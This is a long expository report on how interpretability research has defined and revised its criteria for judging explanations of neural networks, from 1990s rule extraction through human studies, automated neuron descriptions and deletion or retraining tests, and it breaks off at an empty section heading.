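# How Interpretability Research Has Chosen and Revised Its Criteria of Success

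## What interpretability research studies and what it has counted as success

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how an AI model turns its inputs into its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which are trained on data rather than programmed with explicit rules, so even the people who built a network often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Some researchers want explanations to help them debug a model or learn something from it, and others because the law may give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Safety is another motive, since nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system might fail. Since the field began in the late 1980s, it has several times revised its criterion of success, meaning what a researcher must show before an explanation, or a method for producing explanations, counts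 as good.

### Networks, activations and explanations

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image or words coded as numbers, and the last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each of two categories. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on examples with known answers.

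In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort posts from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. But when they examined an individual prediction, the words that influenced it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. Their classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model. The example used throughout this report is a hypothetical small neural network that has learned the same task from the same posts and uses the same shortcut.

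One way to explain its verdict on a post is a feature attribution, a score for each part of the input according to how much it mattered to the output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, computes such scores by experiment. It deletes random subsets of words from the post, runs the model on every altered copy and fits a simple weighted sum of words to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, the explanation of a post x is

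ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, g is a candidate explanation, L measures how badly g mimics f on inputs near x (πₓ determines what counts as near), and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω simply caps the number of words in the explanation. The formula thus asks for a match with the model and for brevity, and the two pull against each other.

Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. A researcher might report that a certain unit in the middle of the network has a high activation whenever a post contains message headers. In this kind of work, "feature" often means a pattern in the activations rather than a part of the input. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few such features. A more ambitious explanation describes a circuit, a subset of the network's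 components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In this example, the circuit might run from the input "Posting" to the header unit and then, through a large weight, to the output "Atheism". Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, mention a real counterpart in language models, where groups of neurons are responsible for copying content.

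### Why there is usually no answer key

The classifier's predictions are easy to check because every post came from a known discussion group. There is no such record of the true reasons for its predictions, and people can't write one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) observes that anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The header words look like a convincing discovery partly because relying on them would be such an embarrassing flaw, but that doesn't show whether the classifier really uses them.

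Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes for an answer key, and these measure different qualities. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Usefulness is whether people do a task better with the explanation than without it. An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack another.

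Most readers would accept an explanation of the newsgroup network that highlights "God", "church" and "scripture", since they would look for those words themselves, but it would be false because the network relies on message headers. A forum owner who trusted this explanation would install the classifier, which would then fail on posts without those headers. Some systems can produce such false explanations because they train a second model to generate text resembling the explanations people gave. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this text may fail to describe the first model's decisions, however plausible it sounds.

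A printout of every weight in the network and every multiplication it performs on one post would be completely faithful, because it would contain no error, but hardly anybody could do anything with it. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about simpler models, arguing that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users cannot be expected to understand it, even when they can inspect every weight.

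The short list "Posting", "Host", "Re" is far more useful, because it is enough to reject the classifier or to go back and clean the data. But the list is incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues found that with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often, which would work no better on a new forum. A developer who corrected only for the three listed words would still ship a flawed classifier. The list also describes only one post. LIME is designed to match the model near a single post, and the words that matter there may matter little elsewhere.

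How complete an explanation needs to be depends on who is using it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, treat completeness as a criterion separate from faithfulness and note that it can conflict with compactness. They suggest that an engineer debugging a system may insist on a faithful explanation, while a layperson using the same system to make a decision might accept a less faithful one that is shorter.

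### What the 1990s measured

Much of this was already visible in the earliest work, in which researchers tried to turn trained networks into readable "if … then" rules. The first such method appeared in 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reports that many papers followed in the 1990s, and that the field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, until the recent revival of interpretability.

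Evaluation in those years began informally. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks that recognise certain sites in DNA, and judged the rules by accuracy and comprehensibility. They measured accuracy, but assessed comprehensibility by reading the rules. They conceded that the rules were "somewhat murky" but found them vastly easier to follow than the original network of 3,000 links.

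Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, gave the field its standard list of criteria. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets out the usual definitions:

- Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- Accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency holds if rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples alike.
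- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Researchers already treated fidelity and comprehensibility as separate quantities two decades before the current wave of research. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the same period, Craven and Shavlik built a decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the input) by querying a network on as many real and artificial examples as they needed. On 303 heart-disease cases, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a conventional tree learned directly from the data 71.0%. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test examples, which is a measure of its fidelity.

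They called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted the parts of the tree instead. Their heart-disease tree had fewer decision points than the conventional one (an average of 11.8 against 17.5) but slightly more symbols in those decision points (20.8 against 17.5). Which tree counts as easier to read therefore depends on the measure, and no readers took part in the experiment.

Fidelity compares only outputs, so it cannot establish faithfulness in the sense defined above. Suppose that every test post containing the word "Posting" also contains "Host". A rule that looks only for "Host" then agrees with the newsgroup network on all of those posts, even if the network ignores "Host". The rule would have perfect fidelity on those posts but give the wrong explanation for the network's outputs.

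Zhou's own complaint was that fidelity and accuracy conflict. Wherever the network makes a mistake, the rules must either copy it, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou thought the conflict arose because researchers had mixed two goals. Only accuracy matters when the goal is to replace the network with readable rules, and only fidelity matters when the goal is to understand the network. For understanding, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign. Rules based on religious vocabulary might well classify new posts more accurately than the newsgroup network, but they would hide the fault that an investigator needs to find. The confusion continued after the 1990s. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, finds that many later researchers still score their explanations on a mixture of measures, some of which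 conflict.

### Lipton's complaint

By 2016, deep networks had renewed interest in interpretability, but Lipton argued that researchers did not agree on what the word meant. They called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton found at least five goals behind it in the literature: trust in a model, clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model will work under new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

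These goals call for different evidence. A sociologist who wants to learn how believers and atheists write doesn't need the same evidence as a forum owner deciding whether to install the classifier. Lipton gives a medical example in which whether a model's reasoning was good depended on what the model was used for. The model, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died, but it would have been dangerous to use the model to decide who needed treatment first.

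Lipton also separated transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. One form of transparency was *simulatability*, which for Lipton meant that a person could work through the model's entire calculation in a reasonable time. (Later writers mostly use the word for how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's behaviour.) Rules and decision trees are not inherently transparent by this standard, since a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a compact neural network. This undercuts an assumption behind much of the rule-extraction work.

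Lipton recommended that authors settle on a definition of interpretability before claiming it, and that anyone proposing post-hoc explanations state an objective and present evidence of meeting it. Lipton also warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations".

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation

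Lipton had asked what researchers wanted from interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked how researchers could tell whether they had achieved it. They wrote that researchers at the time relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". In their account, researchers either concluded that a system must be interpretable because it was useful in some application, or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

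*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, or a shortened version of it. For the newsgroup classifier, the experimenter would recruit forum moderators, give explanations to some of them and see whether those moderators reject the faulty model more often. An important comparison is with explanations written by humans. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for, but it requires time, money and scarce experts.

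*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. These tasks can give different results. Volunteers choosing between the lists "God, church, scripture" and "Posting, Host, Re" could easily prefer the first, even though the network relies on the second. If they used the first list to predict the network's output on a Christian's post with "Posting" in its header, they would get it wrong and the experimenter would notice.

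*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of words in a list, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and involves no people. Craven and Shavlik's node counts are an example. This avoids the expense of experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once such experiments had validated the proxy. They also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

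The scheme has no separate category for faithfulness. An explanation may help a moderator for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true, and a word list can be short whether or not the network uses the words. The scheme also left open how the simpler tests relate to those that use real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table of how methods perform on real tasks, which researchers could use to learn which stand-ins predict success, and acknowledged that filling it would be expensive. Five years later, Liao and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, still described the design of good simplified tasks as an open question.

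### How the standards changed, in outline

Madsen and colleagues list a series of papers from 2018 onwards that disputed the faithfulness of feature attributions, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) shifted attention from definitions to research practice. The dates below are approximate and mark when each kind of evidence became more influential. Older kinds remained in use.

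| Period | Kind of evidence | What a researcher had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to early 2000s | Scores for extracted rules | The rules give the same answers as the network and are few enough to read |
| 2013 to 2017 | Human judgement | The explanation looks sensible to people, or helps them with a task |
| 2018 to 2022 | Tests of faithfulness | The explanation depends on what the model has learned, and the inputs it marks as important do affect the output |
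| 2020 onwards | Interventions inside the model | Changing the parts of a proposed circuit changes the behaviour as predicted |
| 2023 to 2024 | Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders | A few learned features are enough to rebuild the model's activations closely |
| 2025 onwards | Useful tasks | The method beats simpler ones at a job outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful text |
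| 2025 onwards, with earlier trials | Planted flaws | Investigators find a defect that other researchers trained into the model on purpose |
| 2025 onwards | Audits of released models | The method yields evidence that bears on a safety judgement about a model in actual use |

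## Judging explanations by people, and by language models in their place

Researchers have used people to judge explanations in three ways. They have asked people whether an explanation looks right, and they have compared explanations with evidence that people marked themselves. Both methods measure plausibility. Researchers have also measured usefulness by testing whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do and correct its mistakes.

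### Overlap with human-marked evidence

A rating study needs new volunteers for every new method. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by gathering seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. A program can compare any method's explanations with the same marks.

Suppose the newsgroup network from the earlier example labels the post "Posting again because I still doubt God exists" as atheist. A person marks "doubt God exists" as the evidence, and an explanation method highlights "still doubt God exists". The usual scores are:

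- Precision, the share of the highlighted words that the person also marked: 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of the person's words that the method highlighted: 3/3 = 1.
- F1, which combines the two: 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86.
- Intersection over union, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either: 3/4 = 0.75. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match.

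These scores are about as high as a second person would get. When DeYoung and colleagues checked how well individual people agreed with the reference marks, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 depending on the dataset. But the explanation with these scores is false, because the network in this example relies on "Posting". A true explanation, which would highlight only "Posting", would share no words with the person's selection and would score 0, the lowest possible score, on all four measures.

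DeYoung and colleagues added separate tests of faithfulness that delete words from the input. The evidence marked by annotators is often incomplete, because they may stop once they have enough to justify an answer. A method that finds other good evidence then loses points. For some of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new marks that cover all the evidence.

### Predicting and correcting the model

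In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability and tried to fix some flaws in earlier experiments. Several of those experiments had asked people to predict the model's output on the same example that the explanation described. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so it reveals the answer. None of the earlier experiments had included a control in which people saw the same examples without explanations. And if a model is usually right, people can predict its output well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation.

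The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the "forward" test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the "counterfactual" test, the student saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The cases were split evenly between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

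In Hase and Bansal's study, students gave 2,166 responses across five explanation methods. Without explanations, they correctly predicted the film-review model's output about 63% of the time and the income model's 71% of the time. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income model, with a margin of error of 9 points, but by only 1 point on film reviews. A method that points to a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, also with a wide margin of error. No other comparison showed a clear difference. The two improvements are tentative, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and about one would pass their significance threshold by chance even if no explanation helped.

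Their qualitative examples suggest one reason explanations fail, which is that knowing what is enough to produce an output doesn't tell you what would change it. For one review that the model judged positive, a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The edited review no longer contained that word, so the rule did not apply and gave the students no help. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after the students saw explanations from the various methods.

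The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating even though it had barely helped. For those reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict helpfulness, though they could not rule out a modest link.

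Someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, and people saw either its output alone or its weights as well. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

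In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula with its weights best predicted its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature version, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The test ended with a made-up apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

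The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US norm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and when they added a note in the fourth experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople using a linear formula, so the result may not apply to engineers inspecting a neural network. Still, a two-feature formula would have satisfied almost any measure of comprehensibility from the 1990s, and showing it to people made them worse at catching a large error.

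### Whether plausibility should be a target

Overlap scores and ratings remained popular, partly because overlap is easy to compute. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) cite a review in which plausibility was the most common of twelve criteria, used by 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They argue that researchers should neither evaluate nor optimise explanation methods for plausibility.

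Jin and colleagues grant that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, but any model is sometimes wrong. Suppose the newsgroup network labels a believer's post as atheist, and the explanation highlights the word "doubt". A moderator finds this sensible and accepts the label. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. If researchers select methods for plausibility, explanations become more convincing for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and people lose a cue that they should step in. The person and the model together then cannot do better than whichever of them is stronger alone. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that Jin and colleagues cite, explanations of this kind led 47 law students to place more trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

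They also reject human marks as the standard for a correct explanation, because an explanation has to describe how the *model* decided, and the model may decide quite differently from a person. Human labels are a sensible standard for a classifier, which is meant to reproduce human judgement. Training a model to use the same evidence as people may well improve the model, but that isn't evidence that the method explaining it is good.

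People should be able to understand an explanation, which rules out a printout of every weight, but they don't have to agree with the reasoning it describes. Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations help people understand, but deny that understanding requires plausibility. The list "Posting, Host, Re" from the newsgroup classifier supports them. Anyone can understand it, and it is valuable because no sensible person would sort posts that way. A prediction test measures whether people can follow an explanation more directly than a rating does.

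Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility in a smaller role. They suggest tuning explanation methods so that explanations are plausible when the prediction is correct and odd when it is wrong. People could then take an odd explanation as a warning of a possible error.

### A language model as describer and judge

Experiments with people are too slow for explaining a language model piece by piece. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed both the describing and the judging to GPT-4, then a new and much larger model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

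1. **Explain.** The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and pick out the 20 that activate a given neuron most. GPT-4 receives these texts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
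3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Bills and colleagues used a simulatability test with a language model in place of Hase and Bansal's students, and a neuron in place of a whole model. This test has an advantage over ratings because it checks predictions against the neuron's real activations. It also carries a new risk that GPT-4 might write descriptions that work for GPT-4 but mean little to a person. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

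Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Scores dropped in later layers and in larger models, which is a problem for a method meant for the largest models. Bills and colleagues also searched for *directions* (weighted combinations of neurons) that would score well. In one layer, the directions they found averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This could mean that neurons are the wrong unit to explain, but a search that maximises a score will also exploit any bias in how the score is calculated.

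Scoring by correlation favours broad descriptions. For example, a neuron might activate on only one token in a 100-token text, while GPT-4, working from a description that is too general, predicts activation on that token and one other. Half of GPT-4's positive predictions are wrong, yet the correlation is 0.70. EleutherAI, a research group, made the same criticism, using the example of a description that leads the simulator to mark the word "stop" in every context. In its alternative, called detection, a language model uses the description to judge which whole passages activate the unit. The test includes passages that activate the unit weakly or strongly and random passages that do not activate it, so the experimenter can see both what the description misses and what it wrongly includes.

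Correlation also ignores what the neuron does to the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for this, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how far GPT-2's output moves:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

Here D(predicted) is the change in GPT-2's next-token probabilities after the replacement, and D(average) is the change when the researchers instead hold the neuron at its average activation. A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than a constant scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht call this score the gold standard, but it took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

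In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text about a concept and on no other text. They also intervened on the neuron to test whether it carries that concept through the model's computation. Even among the descriptions that GPT-4 had scored most confidently, they found high error rates and little or no causal effect.

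People still do some of this evaluation. *Beyond Top Activations* describes a way to make human rating of neuron descriptions in image models about 40 times cheaper. In this method, raters also look at images other than those that activate a neuron most.

### Descriptions that change with the text

A description of a neuron can be convincing on one collection of texts and fail on others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which appeared two years before the work of Bills and colleagues, tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on four collections of sentences. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and recounted an event. Among sentences from novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A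 researcher with only one of these collections would have found a simple description and had no reason to doubt it.

Neuron 221 was typical, in that the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random draw or the top ten for a neuron or a *random direction*, which is an arbitrary combination of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and only 14% of the random draws. Comparing the neurons with the random draws alone would have suggested that the neurons were meaningful.

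Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT's activations are arranged. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Each collection of text covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. Some neurons did respond consistently to particular words, but this was hard to tell from one collection alone, so the researchers recommended always testing on several.

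The exact figures may not apply to later work, because these "neurons" were the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer uses to summarise a whole sentence. Later studies mostly examine the hidden units of a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The result for random directions matters for both kinds of unit, because it means that a description people find clear is not evidence that the researcher picked the right unit to describe.

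### The reassessment of neurons in 2026

Poor scores and unstable descriptions were among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders. In autumn 2026, three publications argued that this move had been a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, is an essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had earlier started the OpenAI project. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), is Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

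| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons whose description scores at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| Bills and colleagues, as reported by Cammarata | Neurons that are interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Anthropic, as reported by Cammarata | Points out of 14 from a human rater | 0 for the median neuron |
| Cammarata | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% |
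| Tigges and colleagues | How often a description correctly predicts whether a neuron activates on a passage, tested against random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change since 2023, and both probably matter. But no two rows of the table measure the same thing, so the table can't show how much neurons themselves have improved.

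Cammarata's 90% is a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, so a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two successes. The estimate also depends on what "one job" means. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone looking only at the final list of texts might see unrelated triggers, but Cammarata, who watched the neuron develop during training, sees one job with an offshoot. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, so the estimate also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and puts little weight on the number, which stayed in the essay because early reviewers felt lost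 without one.

Tigges and colleagues tried to show that the weak activations can be ignored. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 2.9%. For the remaining strong activations, they replaced a neuron's real behaviour with behaviour simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The test resembles the ablation score and is more convincing than the 95% in the table, because even a vague description may be enough to distinguish the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text.

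Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, so it has a single job when judged by its output. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The criterion is lenient in one way, since a neuron that contributes one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others would still pass. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* examines whether such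 neurons are useful for safety work.

The claim that only a few neurons matter at a time has independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. But the size of the effect again depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number matters to someone who has to read the neurons' descriptions, so larger models are more work despite the smaller share.

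The same post recalculated Goodfire's own figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks ("experts"), while one shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons.

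*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more basic objection, about the texts on which explanations are tested. It argues that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has yet seen, so success on familiar text is less interesting. It calls for tests on gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, odd strings that make models behave erratically, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). As a minimum standard, it proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

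testingthewaters offered no experiments, but inneratom-ai found something two weeks later that points the same way. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness in those models thus came from the sorting of the text. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the effect there could be smaller.

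## Testing explanations by changing the input or scrambling the model

People's judgments cannot settle whether an explanation is true of a model, so researchers began experimenting on the model itself. Some experiments change the input and measure how much the output changes. Others replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes something the model learned. Most of these tests date from the late 2010s, when feature attributions for images and text were the main kind of explanation.

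### Deleting the marked words

If the newsgroup network really used the words that an explanation marks as important, deleting them should change its output, and deleting everything else should leave the output about the same. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of marked words, and m is the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally chose. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low score means that the marked words are enough.)

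Suppose the network gives "atheist" a probability of 0.92 for the post from the previous section, "Posting again because I still doubt God exists".

| Marked words | Probability after deleting them | Probability from them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| "doubt God exists" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Both scores favour "Posting", the explanation that got 0 for overlap with a person's selection.

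Many methods score every word instead of selecting a set. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the drops in probability, using a random ordering of the words as a control. On film reviews, the average drop was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights (explained below) and 0.058 for the random order. LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human marks in five. On reports of medical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with people, against 0.014 for a random order, but its comprehensiveness was no better than random. The model did poorly on that task, which makes it hard for any method to stand out, so the film reviews are the fairer comparison.

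### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A network may fail on a post with missing words, or a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, simply because it never saw such inputs in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so unfamiliarity accounted for most of the original drop.

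Their remedy was ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five new networks on the altered images at each level. If an attribution method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the useless features first, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

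Hooker and colleagues then tested three common methods for images. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. The results below are for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs on which the network was 66.65% accurate before any removal. Lower accuracy after removal means the method ranked the pixels better.

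| How the top 90% of pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad (how much the gradients vary over 15 noisy copies of the image) | 9.2% |
| At random | 38.1% |
| By an edge filter, which ignores the network | 44.3% |
| Gradients | 56.1% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% |

On one dataset, removing the pixels that the three common methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Overall, these methods did no better than random removal on ImageNet or on photographs of food. VarGrad and a close relative, SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better on all three datasets.

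Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one. If somebody deletes "Posting", "Host" and "Re" from every post and trains the newsgroup network again, the new network could switch to the names of frequent posters, as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier did. Accuracy might barely fall, and a true explanation of the first network would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundant features can delay the drop, and recommended looking for a sharp fall at higher levels of removal. But a bad ranking also produces a late fall, as their artificial data showed. ROAR is therefore better evidence of where a dataset's information lies than of which information a particular network uses.

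*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a variant called ROAD also have a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of attribution maps. This bias may be relevant to the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image, but they could not explain why removing whole objects did so much better.

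### Randomising the weights

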